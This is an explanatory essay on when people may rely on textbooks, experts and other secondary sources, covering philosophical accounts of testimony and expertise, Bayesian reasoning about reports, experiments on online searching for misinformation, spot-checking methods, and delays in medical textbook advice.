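# Trusting textbooks, expert feeds and other secondary sources when one cannot check the evidence

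## Why almost everyone relies on other people's reports of the evidence

The epistemology of testimony is the branch of philosophy that asks when people may believe something because someone else told them. Testimony is any statement that someone offers as true and that another person may believe on that person's word. A neighbour's remark about a closed road is testimony, and so is a line in a medical textbook. On subjects like medicine, economics and history, most testimony reaches people through secondary sources. These sources, such as textbooks, reviews, official web pages and experts' posts, report or summarise evidence that others gathered. Few readers can check them, because they lack the training, the data or the time. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, finds this worry as far back as Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender.

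### From the clinic to the reader

Most people who believe that amlodipine, a common drug, lowers blood pressure, including most who take it, have never seen any relevant measurements, except perhaps a few readings of their own blood pressure.

Even the people who run a clinical trial rely on other people's reports. *The combination of amlodipine/valsartan 5/160 mg produces less peripheral oedema than amlodipine* describes a trial that ran in 148 centres in 12 countries during 2007. Patients took 5 mg of amlodipine for four weeks. Those whose blood pressure stayed too high then received, at random, either 10 mg of amlodipine or a pill that combined 5 mg with valsartan. The investigators wanted to know which treatment caused less swelling for the same fall in pressure. They relied on other people's work to establish that amlodipine lowers blood pressure at all. None of them could have watched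 the readings at all 148 centres, so they trusted local staff to measure properly and record what they saw, and they trusted patients to take the pills.

Reviewers also rely on readings that other people took. *Antihypertensive drug effects on long-term blood pressure* pooled 52 large trials with 363,684 participants. A year or more after the trials began, people on active treatment had a systolic pressure (the upper of the two figures) 5.1 mm Hg lower on average than people on placebo. That figure is for blood-pressure drugs in general, not just amlodipine. The reviewers had each patient's data, which brought them closer to the evidence than published averages would have, but they still had to accept the readings as recorded. Sometimes a reader is not even given a paper to open. *Efficacy and Tolerability of Telmisartan Plus Amlodipine in Asian Patients* tabulates five studies, and for four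 of them the reference is "Data on file". The table does give registry numbers, so a reader can learn that the trials exist.

The finding is very short by the time it reaches students. In *Pharmacology for Nurses* (2024), a free textbook from the publisher OpenStax, the entry for amlodipine lists "Lowers blood pressure" among its effects. A student who learns this trusts the book's authors, who cannot have rerun the trials behind every drug they cover. Another online course book reprints the chapter, *Calcium Channel Blockers*, so its students depend on the same authors through one more intermediary.

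The general public usually gets research news from a web page or a post. In *New online tool could revolutionise how high blood pressure is treated*, Rodgers announces a calculator that estimates how well blood-pressure treatments work, and cites a review of placebo-controlled trials published in *The Lancet* in 2025. Someone who believes the announcement trusts Rodgers, who trusts the reviewers, who trust the trial investigators, who trust the nurses who took the readings. Mistakes can enter at each step, but even when none do, the reader has only a report of the evidence.

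### Experts, real and reputed

At nearly every step in passing on evidence, somebody treats somebody else as an expert. Goldman defines an expert in a subject as someone who holds more true beliefs about it, or fewer false ones, than the great majority of people. Someone could meet that standard while knowing little if most people are badly wrong, so Goldman also requires a substantial body of true beliefs, though he admits that the threshold is vague. An expert must also be able to use this knowledge to reach true answers to new questions. A non-expert, whom philosophers often call a "novice" or "layperson", is someone who cannot judge the evidence on a question directly.

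Fileva (2022), in *What Do Experts Know?*, objects that having many true beliefs about a subject does not make someone an expert. Someone can read the right books on cosmology, learn a great many truths and even understand them fairly well, and still not be a cosmologist. Fileva thinks such a reader lacks the ability to form justified beliefs about the subject without relying entirely on another expert's word. A pathologist, for example, has to be able to examine the tissue. The objection works well against a definition that only counts true beliefs, but less well against Goldman's full definition, since a person who only repeats what the books contain will usually fail on a new question. It still matters for secondary sources, because the writer of a summary may be such a reader. Goldman allows for this case with a weaker sense of "expert", which covers people who know the state of the evidence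 and what the leading researchers think of it, whether or not their own answers to the main questions are right.

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) had already raised a different problem for definitions that tie expertise to truth. If experts are the people with the true views, often nobody, including the experts, can say who the experts are, because nobody can say which view is true. Hardwig preferred to look for sustained and relevant inquiry, which an outsider has at least some chance of detecting. Goldman in effect replies by distinguishing real experts, who meet the truth-linked definition, from reputed experts, who are widely believed to meet it and may or may not. Readers hope to find a real expert but usually have to rely on reputation.

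A consensus exists when nearly all the experts on a question agree on an answer. A school is a group of experts who share teachers, methods or assumptions and so tend to give the same answers. A reader who knows only that many experts agree cannot tell whether they reached the answer independently or learned it from the same source.

### Why scientists are in the same position

Hardwig's paper is best known for its claim that experts also depend on other people's reports of the evidence, although it is natural to assume that they know things first-hand.

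Hardwig's argument begins with ordinary people. Suppose A has evidence for a claim and B has none. B may still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons, for instance because B knows that A carried out the inquiry the question calls for. Hardwig holds that B then has a good reason to believe the claim, even if B could not have done the inquiry, cannot judge how well A did it, and would not understand the result. Believing something because a source believes it, without judging the evidence oneself, is deference. Hardwig's main defense of its rationality is that if deference were irrational, a great many beliefs in any complex society would be irrational too, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

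Hardwig's laboratory example is a 1983 physics paper in which 99 authors measured how often a beam of light produces particles with a property called charm. One of them, William Bugg, explained to Hardwig how the work was done. The experiment was part of a series that cost perhaps $10 million. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about 50 more. The team then split into five regional groups, which looked through more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 events to isolate 47 that showed charm. One group, with about a third of the data, spent some 60 person-years on its share. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in their own paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none of them could have made the changes to theory that the result might require, and most theorists could not have run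 the experiment.

Hardwig admits that particle physics is an extreme case, but he thinks researchers in any complex field depend on one another's evidence in the same way, because most footnotes that cite earlier work are appeals to authority. Scientists repeat a colleague's experiment only when it is important and something about it looks wrong. Experts therefore spend much of their working day relying on others as a layperson would, even in their own field. In Hardwig's view, either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence for it, or the knowledge belongs to the community and not to any single member.

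In a second paper, from 1991, Hardwig concluded that scientists have "no alternative to trust", including trust in one another's character (quoted in Kappel 2014, *Believing on Trust*). Hardwig called this trust "at least partially blind", having found little that could replace it. Safeguards against fraud catch too few people, and self-interest is a weak guarantee of honesty where cheats often escape detection.

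Goldman thinks this concedes too much. A non-expert who lacks the expert's reasons for a claim can still have reasons to believe it that concern the expert, such as credentials or a record of past success (two of the five kinds of evidence Goldman examines). Miller and Freiman's *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour* lists several philosophers who share this view and gives Miller's reply. The reply concerns a scientist who hears two colleagues announce discoveries. One has sound evidence and the other has defective evidence, but the scientist cannot tell them apart. The scientist gains knowledge only from the first. Since everything on the scientist's side is the same in both cases, the difference must lie in the colleagues' evidence, which the scientist does not have.

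Miller's cases seem to show that checking a source's credentials, however thoroughly, cannot replace the evidence itself. They do not show that such checks are useless. "Partially blind" is about right for the trust that remains, because readers cannot see the grounds for a claim but can often learn something about the person making it. Kappel's own proposal fits this description. Under it, trust can produce knowledge if the source is competent and sincere, and if the person trusting tends to pick out such sources and would stop trusting when signs of trouble appeared.

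In a more recent reply, *Science Without Trust*, Machery (2025) questions whether this dependence has to involve trust. Someone who trusts a colleague assumes that she has good reasons for what she reports, while someone who only relies on her assumes that she can have good reasons and is trying to. Baseball managers rely in this way on hitters who miss more often than they hit, and a lost hiker may follow directions from a stranger who is not quite sure of them, then ask again at the next opportunity. Machery concludes that science could carry on even if scientists had to stop trusting one another. They would still depend on one another's reports, however, as the hiker still depends on other people's directions. The argument also deals only with scientists, and it requires the person who relies on a report to believe only that it might be true, whereas a patient deciding whether to take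 a pill would want to know how likely it is to be true.

### How far a report should move a reader

Probability theory has a rule for this. A person's credence in a claim is how likely that person takes it to be, from 0 to 1. Odds express the same thing as a ratio of the chance that the claim is true to the chance that it is false, so a credence of 0.75 is odds of 3 to 1. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule for changing a credence in the light of new information is a single multiplication:

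new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the report if the claim is false. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. If C is the claim and R is the report, then P(C given R) equals P(C) × P(R given C) / P(R), and the matching equation holds for not-C. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(R) and gives the rule.

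Suppose a reader starts at even odds on whether a claim is true, and a source then asserts it. The source would have asserted the claim with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so the reader's odds should move from 1:1 to 3:1, which raises their credence from 50% to 75%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 such claims, the source asserts 45 of the 50 true ones and 15 of the 50 false ones, so 45 of its 60 assertions, or 75%, are true.

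The reader's starting credence also matters. A reader who thought the claim had only a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) should move to odds of 3 to 9, a credence of 25%, after the same report. How readily a source asserts the claim does not by itself determine how strong the evidence is. A source that would assert it with probability 0.9 whether or not it was true has a ratio of 1 and should not change any reader's credence. A source that asserts it with probability 0.3 if true and 0.1 if false does so far less often, but its report is as strong as the one in the example because its ratio is also 3.

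Hardwig denied that B's reasons for believing A are evidence for the claim, because the case for the claim is no stronger after B finds out about A's evidence than it was before. B's discovery does add nothing to the world's total evidence, but Hardwig was wrong about B's own evidence. Under the rule, any report with a likelihood ratio above 1 should raise B's credence, and in that sense it is evidence for B. Hardwig allowed that the dispute depends on what one means by "evidence", and said that most of his argument needs only the weaker point that B's reasons depend on A's. That weaker point holds under the rule, since the ratio is above 1 only if A, or somebody further up the chain, is responding to the facts.

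The rule cannot supply the two probabilities, and Miller's pair of colleagues shows why they are hard to find. Suppose a careful source and a careless one would each assert a true claim with probability 0.9, but the careful source would assert a false one with probability 0.1 and the careless one with probability 0.5. Their likelihood ratios are 9 and 1.8. A reader who starts from even odds and knows which source is speaking should end at 90% after hearing the careful one and at about 64% after hearing the careless one. A reader who cannot tell them apart, and thinks either equally likely, has to average 0.1 and 0.5 to get 0.3. The ratio is then 3 again, and the credence is 75% whichever source is speaking. To do better, the reader must learn something about how the report was made. The next questions are what makes a source's likelihood ratio high or low, and how much of that a reader can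 find out from the report alone.

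## Taking an expert's word or looking into it oneself

Readers often meet a claim before they know anything about the person making it. Reductionists in the epistemology of testimony think they should not believe it until they have evidence that the person is reliable. On this view, the authority of testimony "reduces" to that of ordinary observation. Anti-reductionists think people may believe what others tell them by default, much as they believe their own eyes, and need evidence about the speaker only when something gives them reason to doubt. Both camps can accept Bayes' rule, but they disagree about whether a reader who knows nothing about a source may start with a likelihood ratio above 1.

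### Whether a speaker's word needs backing

The Scottish philosopher David Hume took the reductionist side in 1748, holding that people have reason to trust witnesses only because they have seen how often witnesses' reports match the facts. The best argument for this is that speakers lie and make mistakes, and someone who believes them without evidence has no defence against either. Elizabeth Fricker, who defended a version of the position in the 1990s, argued that a default right to believe what one is told would license gullibility. She requires a hearer to assess only the particular speaker, not to prove that people in general tell the truth. In conversation, this mostly means watching for signs of dishonesty or ignorance. A printed sentence looks the same whether or not its author hesitated over it, so the reader of a textbook has far fewer of these signs to go on.

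Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume's, replied that trust cannot come from experience, because it is strongest in small children, who have the least experience. Reid was right about children, but a universal habit can still be unjustified. C. A. J. Coady's 1992 argument is harder to answer. Nobody has personally checked more than a tiny fraction of the reports they believe against the facts, so nobody has the evidence that reductionists demand. A reader who tries to check a textbook's claim about a drug will usually check it against a trial report, which is also testimony.

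Tyler Burge and Richard Foley therefore make trust the starting point. Burge's Acceptance Principle, which Goldman quotes, entitles a person to accept any statement they understand "unless there are stronger reasons not to do so". Burge holds that this entitlement does not rest on experience. He argues that an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational mind, and that rational minds tend towards the truth. Foley argues that people have to trust their own minds, and that because other people's minds are much like theirs, it would be inconsistent to give others no trust. Goldman doubts that Foley can call this right to trust others "fundamental", since it depends on self-trust and Foley also says that people have more reason to trust themselves when they disagree with someone else.

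Goldman also thinks philosophers gave up on the reductionist answer too soon. A young child mostly hears people talk about things in plain view, such as the cat or the toy under the piano, and can see that the speaker is looking at them. The child therefore has decent evidence that people usually talk about what they are in a position to know. Goldman offers this suggestion tentatively, and it works less well for secondary sources, because the child's evidence covers only cases where the speaker's access to the facts was visible, and readers cannot see whether a textbook author looked at the trial data.

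A reader usually knows something about the source, and that knowledge can easily outweigh any default right to believe it. Goldman imagines someone resting in a parked car with their eyes closed, listening to a person nearby describe the passing traffic. The listener may well be entitled to believe the description, but not after looking up and seeing that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Default rights don't help when two experts contradict each other, because the reader has the same default right to believe each of them and cannot be right to believe both. The choice has to depend on what the reader can find out about the experts or about what other people think. Goldman concludes that one can study that choice without first settling the dispute between Hume and Reid.

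### Whether an expert's word should replace one's own reasons

A reader who has good grounds to trust a textbook may still find a claim in it that seems wrong. According to the pre-emption view, the reader should then set their own reasons aside. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed this view for authority over actions. For example, two people who take a quarrel to an arbitrator are supposed to act on the ruling, not weigh it alongside their original reasons. Linda Zagzebski extended the view to belief in 2012. She argued that if a reader has good grounds to think they will reach the truth more often by believing what an authority believes than by working things out themselves, the authority's belief replaces the reader's own reasons. Jennifer Lackey disagrees and treats an expert as an adviser, whose word is one piece of evidence, often a very strong one, to weigh with the rest.

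The main argument for pre-emption is that experts have better track records. If a textbook is right on 95% of a set of yes-or-no questions and a student working alone is right on 60%, the student will be right on 95% by always believing the textbook. They will do worse if they sometimes overrule it, unless they can tell when the textbook is wrong.

Properly weighing both opinions leads to the same answers as deferring to the textbook. Suppose that the student's mistakes are independent of the textbook's. Their answers then differ on 41% of the questions, with the textbook right on 38% (0.95 × 0.4) and the student on 3% (0.05 × 0.6). The textbook is therefore right in about 93% of disagreements, so a student who weighs both opinions will always choose its answer. On the other 59% of questions, their answers agree and are right about 97% of the time. Weighing only changes how sure the student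 is, lowering their confidence a little after a disagreement and raising it a little after an agreement.

The two views differ when the student has an unusually strong reason of their own. Since the odds that the textbook is right are 19 to 1, a student who weighs their own reasons against it should overrule it only on evidence that is more than 19 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. A mere sense that the claim must be wrong is rarely close to that strong. Many people find it incredible when they read in a statistics textbook that a group of 23 has a better than even chance of including two people with the same birthday. Because people react this way even though the claim is true, their surprise is very weak evidence that the book is wrong.

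Suppose a nursing student has handled packets of amlodipine in 5 mg and 10 mg tablets, and reads in a textbook that the usual dose is 50 mg. Those packets would be very surprising if the textbook were right, so a student who weighs the evidence will conclude that it is wrong. A student who has put their own reasons aside will have to believe the textbook.

Defenders of pre-emption can reply that a misprint is not what the author believes, so it carries no authority. If the author really did misremember the dose, defenders can borrow Raz's distinction between great mistakes and clear ones. A clear mistake is one that a person can spot without redoing the work. For example, if exactly one number in a column has a decimal fraction, a whole-number total must be wrong. An exception for clear mistakes would cover the 50 mg dose. But a student can use the exception only by keeping their own reasons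 in mind while reading, which is most of what Lackey asks for. Lackey is also concerned about predatory authorities, such as a cult leader whom the followers once had good grounds to trust. If the leader's word has replaced all their own reasons, they have no grounds for objecting when the leader tells them something monstrous.

The weighing view seems right about what a reader has reason to believe, but pre-emption is still a sensible rule of thumb for people who overrate their own hunches, and there is evidence that beginners often do.

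### The dispute over "do your own research"

In *Do Your Own Research*, Ballantyne, Celniker and Dunning (2022) treat the slogan as a method of forming beliefs in which people answer questions without relying on experts' answers. The earliest user they could find was Bill Cooper, an American radio broadcaster and conspiracy theorist, though they see the same impulse in Descartes and in the Royal Society's motto, "Take nobody's word for it". They say the advice is impossible to follow literally, since even experts depend on other people's work. They also ask the more practical question of whether untrained people can do research competently.

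They think that whether to take an expert's word or look into something oneself depends on the question. An inquiry is competent only if its way of gathering and judging evidence leads to the right answer often enough and the inquirer is not ignoring a known way for it to go wrong. Someone who sees drops on the window can usually conclude that it is raining, but not if they know that the neighbour's sprinkler often hits the glass. Beginners in a technical field do not know what could mislead them in this way. More effort does not always help either. In the nineteenth century Pierre Wantzel proved that no method using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge can divide every angle into three equal parts, yet amateurs have since spent decades working on supposed solutions and trying to persuade mathematicians that the proof is wrong.

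Beginners may also fail to notice how badly they are doing. Ballantyne and colleagues describe an experiment by Sanchez and Dunning in which participants acted as doctors and diagnosed patients from symptoms that were informative but imperfect. The participants were cautious at first, but after a few diagnoses their confidence rose far above their accuracy. The experimenters called this effect the "beginner's bubble".

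Millar reports in *Epistemic Obligations of the Laity* that the philosopher Neil Levy drew a stronger conclusion in 2006, arguing that on controversial questions laypeople ought to avoid material that contradicts what they already believe. Awkwardly, this means that someone who doubts climate change should avoid the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Millar avoids this result by considering only scientific questions with a clear consensus and arguing that laypeople should avoid material that rejects it, whatever they currently believe. They may still study the evidence for the consensus.

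Millar's main premise is that people cannot simply decide to ignore falsehoods. They tend to reject claims that clash with what they already know, but accept claims they have no background knowledge about. In a 1993 experiment by Gilbert and colleagues, people read statements about a crime, some of them labelled as dubious. Those who did a second task while reading tended to judge the criminal more harshly when the dubious statements made the crime look worse. This supports caution about casual reading, but it is less clear that it supports avoidance by someone who reads slowly and looks for replies. The advice also assumes that the reader has identified the consensus correctly.

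Michael Huemer reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that on most controversial questions it is much easier to find out who the experts are than who is right, so non-experts will do better by believing the experts. The economist David Friedman replies that Huemer underestimates how hard it is to choose experts on questions where people have political or religious reasons to favour one side. Friedman adds that the more people follow the rule "believe the experts", the more partisans gain by controlling who counts as an expert.

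One reason to do one's own research is that errors survive if nobody checks. Friedman describes a document supporting a smoking ban on his campus that cited the Center for Disease Control for a claim about second-hand smoke. He followed the citations and found that the agency had taken the claim from the California EPA, which gave no source for it. Discovering this took no medical training. People who defend doing their own research often appeal to autonomy, and someone who has worked through the evidence may also understand why an answer is right, which nobody gets from deference alone. These are real benefits, but they are weaker arguments because they do not make the answer more likely to be true.

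Friedman needed no training because the question was easier than whether second-hand smoke does the claimed harm. On harder questions, Friedman is close to Huemer. Friedman has taught statistics, but gave up on a dispute about concealed handguns when the statistical arguments became too difficult to follow. Friedman also thinks the right response to a contentious claim is usually to admit that one does not know and cannot find out with reasonable effort. According to Econlib, a website on economics, the two writers' later clarifications narrowed the gap further. An outsider can often find a broken citation, but this shows only that one argument for the claim has failed.

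### Experiments on searching online

For most people, doing research means using a search engine. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, ran five experiments to test whether searching online helps people recognise false news. Each day they picked popular articles from mainstream and low-quality sites and sent them to professional fact-checkers (usually five or six). They classed each article as "true" or "false or misleading" according to the fact-checkers' most common verdict. American participants then judged whether each article's main claim was true.

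In studies 1 and 5, the researchers randomly assigned people to search or not. In studies 2, 3 and 4, each person judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Study 3 reused the articles from study 2 several months after publication, by which time fact-checks might have appeared, and study 4 used only articles about COVID-19. The table shows the change in the share of "true" verdicts, in percentage points.

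| Study | Comparison | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searchers and non-searchers | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | Before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3 | Before and after, months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | Before and after, COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5 | Searchers and non-searchers, searches recorded | +10.7 | +15.0 |

In all five studies, searching made people more likely to believe false articles. In study 2, 17.6% of those who had correctly rejected a false article changed their verdict to "true" after searching, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly accepted one changed to "false or misleading". The before-and-after studies cannot separate the effect of searching from the effect of thinking again, but studies 1 and 5 do not have this problem.

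The right-hand column matters just as much for anyone deciding whether to search. In studies 1 and 5, belief in true articles rose by more than belief in false ones, so searching seems to have made people more ready to believe things in general, and no worse at telling true from false. Whether this helps depends on the share of articles that are true. Searching adds more correct "true" verdicts than mistaken ones when that share is above about 42%, based on the figures from study 5, or about 77%, based on those from study 2. Most news that people read is true, but they probably look up the stories they doubt, and more of those will be false.

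Aslett and colleagues think the harm comes from "data voids", topics on which a search turns up mostly unreliable pages. In study 5, a browser extension recorded the top ten Google results. At least one unreliable news site appeared in 38% of searches about false articles and 15% of searches about true ones. When people pasted in the headline or address of a false article, 77% of searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. For an article warning of an "engineered famine", 63% of searches that included "engineered" returned an unreliable site, but none of the searches for "famine" without that word did. Searchers who saw only very reliable sites were no more likely to believe false articles than people who had not searched. The researchers note that this comparison is not causal, because people's own choice of words affected what they saw.

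The fact-checkers often disagreed, which is another reason for caution. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers kept only articles whose label would have stayed the same if one checker had changed their mind, the effect was in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in two of the four studies they report for the true-or-false measure.

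Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments directly. The closest work, *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025), reanalysed 765 searches from study 5. People who ended up rejecting a false article had made more searches on average (1.82 against 1.53) and had borrowed fewer words from its headline. The paper concludes that how people search matters more than whether they do. But the reanalysis includes only people who searched, and those who chose their own words may have doubted the article from the start.

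Their new experiment gives some reason to suspect this. They gave 200 people a misleading article and a search page, and gave most of them a tip as well. Of those who got no tip, 60% recognised the article as misleading, compared with 55% of those advised to use their own words and 78% of those advised to read all the results before writing a query. The researchers did not test these differences for significance, and the tips made no significant difference to the quality of the search results. Since everyone could search, the experiment does not show whether searching is better than not searching.

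Other studies had more mixed results. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and were sceptical of them even before searching the internet. After they searched, their average credibility rating for the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. In *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results*, only 2.6% of the people who saw an inaccurate result near the top of a list clicked on it. One possible explanation is that people can often spot a bad page among good ones and are misled mainly when the good ones are missing. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025) compared people's answers, some of them on health questions, after they had used a search engine or a chatbot, and found no evidence that those who checked more thoroughly were right more often.

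A verdict from a reliable fact-checker works much better. Bodishtianu, Gaozhao and Zhang (2025), in *The motivation and consequence of fact-checking behavior*, asked 662 Americans to judge 18 news items. Some could press a button, up to nine times, to learn whether an item was true. Among participants paid a flat amount, average accuracy was 54% without the button and 72% with it. Those who had the button used it on 40% of the items. If they were right on all of those and did no better on the rest than people without the button, their accuracy would be 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.54, or about 72%. The whole gain could therefore have come from accepting the fact-checkers' verdicts.

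### Reading what others say about a source

A reader can learn something about a source without believing it outright or repeating its work. The easiest check is to leave the page and look up who is behind it. Educators call this lateral reading, and professional fact-checkers commonly do it. Ballantyne and colleagues cite a field study in American high-school government classes as evidence that schools can teach students to find reliable sources. People in the experiments by Aslett and colleagues mostly searched for the story. Searching for the publisher's name instead may avoid the data void, because it does not depend on a phrase that only unreliable sites use.

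Such a search can reveal that a medical site belongs to a supplement company, or that other researchers don't take a book seriously. It cannot show whether a particular claim is true, because even respected sources are sometimes wrong and those with poor reputations are sometimes right. The reader also has to trust whoever wrote the assessments it turns up.

Published criticism helps more, because a competent critic points to the alleged mistakes and the reader needs to judge only those. Bad criticism can also be informative. John Boswell, a historian at Yale, had argued that early Christianity treated homosexual sex as no worse than other sex outside marriage. Friedman read Boswell's book and then an attack on it by a prominent opponent. Because the attack badly misrepresented the book, Friedman decided that Boswell had a reasonable case. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a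 correct criticism can also have careless supporters. Friedman concedes that other critics might have had better arguments.

### Testing a few claims

A spot check means picking a few of a source's claims and looking into each one properly. The blogger Elizabeth has published a series of spot checks, including *Review of Examine.com’s vitamin write-ups*. Simple factual errors are the easiest problem to find, and bad inferences from correct facts are not much harder. The hardest problem to find is true facts that together give a misleading picture.

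The vitamin review found problems in Examine.com, a site that summarises research on supplements. The site's page on vitamin D said that most studies had found some benefit for premenstrual symptoms. Martin Bernstoff, who did most of the checking for Elizabeth, looked at five studies. Two found no significant difference between the treatment groups, one had no control group, and the other two seemed to show an effect but reported it very badly. On vitamin B12 and depression, the site listed studies that showed a correlation but left out randomised trials that had found no effect. Elizabeth still thought it would take tens of hours to produce something better than one of the site's general write-ups.

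Checking a belief sometimes shows that there is no evidence for it. Elizabeth expected to confirm that eating dirt helps children's immune systems, but after about 90 minutes had found nothing to support it. Popular articles cited the low rate of allergies among Amish children, but those children also live around animals and drink unpasteurised milk. The mouse studies Elizabeth found had put dirt in the animals' bedding or noses, never in their food. Elizabeth concluded that nobody had tested eating dirt, so it might still help.

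The more claims a reader checks without finding an error, the more the reader should trust the source. Suppose a book is either careful, with 10% of its claims wrong, or careless, with 30% wrong. If the reader picks five claims at random, the chance that all five are correct is 0.9⁵, or 59%, for the careful book and 0.7⁵, or 17%, for the careless one. The likelihood ratio is about 3.5, so a reader who started at even odds should now be 78% confident that the book is careful. Ten clean checks would raise that to about 93%. In practice, readers tend to choose claims that are easy to look up, and a source may be more accurate on those than on the rest.

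When a source passes a check, the result also applies only to the kind of material the reader tested. Elizabeth checked the opening of a long history podcast by Darryl Cooper, along with some important later claims, and was relieved that they held up. But Elizabeth thought someone with other motives could have used the same poor data on racial violence in Los Angeles to argue the opposite. A later note on the post keeps the verdict on the history but describes Cooper's output on current events as "increasingly deranged".

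### Minimal-trust investigations

Holden Karnofsky's *Minimal-trust investigations* describes checking a claim without relying on other people's judgement about it. The investigator studies the case for and against the claim until they can keep up with experts on that narrow question. Karnofsky says this takes enormously more work than following a debate or taking a class, and that few people have ever done it.

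The main example comes from Karnofsky's early work at GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities. The usual case for insecticide-treated bed nets is that they cost a few dollars each and randomised trials show they prevent deaths from malaria. A review of the trials by Cochrane, a medical research review network, estimated that the nets save 5.6 lives a year for every 1,000 children protected. Karnofsky read the whole review and many of the original studies. None of them tested the long-lasting nets that charities now hand out, and the most recent ended in 2001, so mosquitoes could have become resistant to the insecticide since then. In some trials, staff visited homes daily or weekly to make sure people used the nets, which charities do not do.

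Each discovery led to a new question, so GiveWell's team looked for surveys of net use and data on insecticide resistance, and went to watch nets being handed out. Some people told them that malaria fell wherever charities distributed nets, but in at least one case the data behind this claim were estimates from a model that already assumed nets reduce malaria. Karnofsky ended up thinking that people use the nets properly perhaps 60–80% of the time, about as often as in the trials, and that the usual case for nets mostly holds up. Most such investigations left GiveWell with far more doubt.

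An investigation like this can find things that a spot check would miss. For example, every sentence in the usual summary could be accurate even if the trials had tested a different kind of net under different conditions. The investigators still relied on other people, because they could not rerun the trials and much of their information on net use came from survey answers. The result also goes out of date, and Karnofsky describes his own view of the nets as outdated.

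Since nobody can do this for more than a few questions, Karnofsky also uses it to decide whom to trust on the rest. He studies a small part of a subject in depth, looks for people who reason well about that part, and relies on them for the other parts. They should be thoughtful and responsive to argument, but they don't have to agree with him, because an outsider can easily misunderstand even the part they have studied. Someone who knows the field very well may also never have looked closely at the part the outsider picked.

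Karnofsky's easiest check needs almost no expertise. When one person criticises another for saying something, Karnofsky looks up the original and reads enough to see whether the criticism describes it fairly. He has found so many of these descriptions to be wrong that he no longer assumes claims about what somebody said are true, even when they come with a quotation.

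## How research findings reach textbooks and what is lost on the way

Karnofsky complained that people often misdescribe what others have said. A research finding usually goes through several descriptions before it reaches a student. Other researchers cite the original paper, someone summarises those papers in a review, and a textbook author condenses the review into a paragraph or a single line. Each step tends to introduce its own kind of error.

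### The steps from paper to page

A textbook author first has to choose what to include from a literature already skewed by journals' preference for striking results. Authors choose very differently. *Not Quite on the Same Page* compares the key terms in five commonly used introductory psychology textbooks. Of 3,878 terms, 71% appeared in only one book and 4% in all five. Some of the difference is probably vocabulary, since two authors can use different names for the same idea. The typical error at this step is omission. An author who describes a famous study but leaves out the failed attempts to repeat it has written nothing false, but readers will be too confident in the result.

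The textbook author then has to compress what is left and usually cuts the qualifications first, which tends to make a finding look simpler and more certain than it is. *Psychology textbooks still misrepresent famous experiments and controversial debates* (Dolan, 2026) gives the example of Phineas Gage, a railroad worker who survived a metal rod blasting through his brain. Textbook authors often write that the accident permanently destroyed his personality, and they tend to leave out the evidence that he later recovered enough to work as a stagecoach driver.

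Authors also copy from earlier books. In a cover story by the Association for Psychological Science, James Kalat, an introductory textbook author himself, remarked on the "inertia of introductory textbooks". Copying can spread one person's mistake through many books, as happened with the advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts. Benjamin Spock recommended putting them on their backs in the 1955 edition of *Baby and Child Care* and on their fronts in the 1956 edition. By 1958 he was arguing that a baby lying on its back was more likely to choke on vomit and might get a flattened head. Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005), in *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, found that many other authors repeated these arguments. A parent who read the same advice in several books might have thought that each author had investigated it independently.

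Most of a general textbook lies outside its author's specialty. Nobody can keep up with the research behind every chapter of an introduction to psychology or medicine. In an unfamiliar field, an author may unknowingly rely on a review that specialists consider one-sided or out of date.

Finally, a printed book stays the same until its next edition, however much the evidence changes. Online publication makes updating easier, but somebody still has to do it. In the James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials*, Rennie and Chalmers wrote in 2009 that no organisation had yet managed to keep its reviews up to date.

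### How late the advice can be

The best-known measurement of the delay comes from medicine. In 1992 Antman and colleagues collected the randomised trials of heart attack treatments and 30 years of advice from review articles and textbook chapters. For each treatment, they pooled the trials again every time a new one appeared, a method called cumulative meta-analysis. They then compared the date when someone could first have shown that the treatment worked with the date when experts began to recommend it.

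Thrombolytic drugs, which dissolve the clot that causes a heart attack, had one of the longest delays between evidence and recommendation. *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction* (Lau and colleagues) pooled the trials of one of these drugs, streptokinase. By 1973, eight trials with 2,432 patients together showed a statistically significant 26% reduction in the odds of death. More than half of the experts did not recommend thrombolytic drugs, even for particular groups of patients, until 13 years after the trials could have shown that they worked. By then the GISSI trial, with almost 12,000 patients, had found fewer deaths among those given streptokinase. *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988) confirmed the benefit in 17,187 patients.

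The figure of 13 years probably overstates how slow the textbook authors were, because nobody had pooled the trials in 1973. An author at the time would have seen eight fairly small studies, most of them inconclusive. It is fairer to count from the publication of a pooled analysis. Most reviewers did not recommend routine use of antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin, until 1986, which was 10 years after pooling could have shown a benefit but 6 years after the first published meta-analysis. Counted the same way, the delay for streptokinase was about 4 years, starting from a 1982 review of the trials. The 1987 edition of the *Oxford Textbook of Medicine* still stated that the benefits of streptokinase had not been established.

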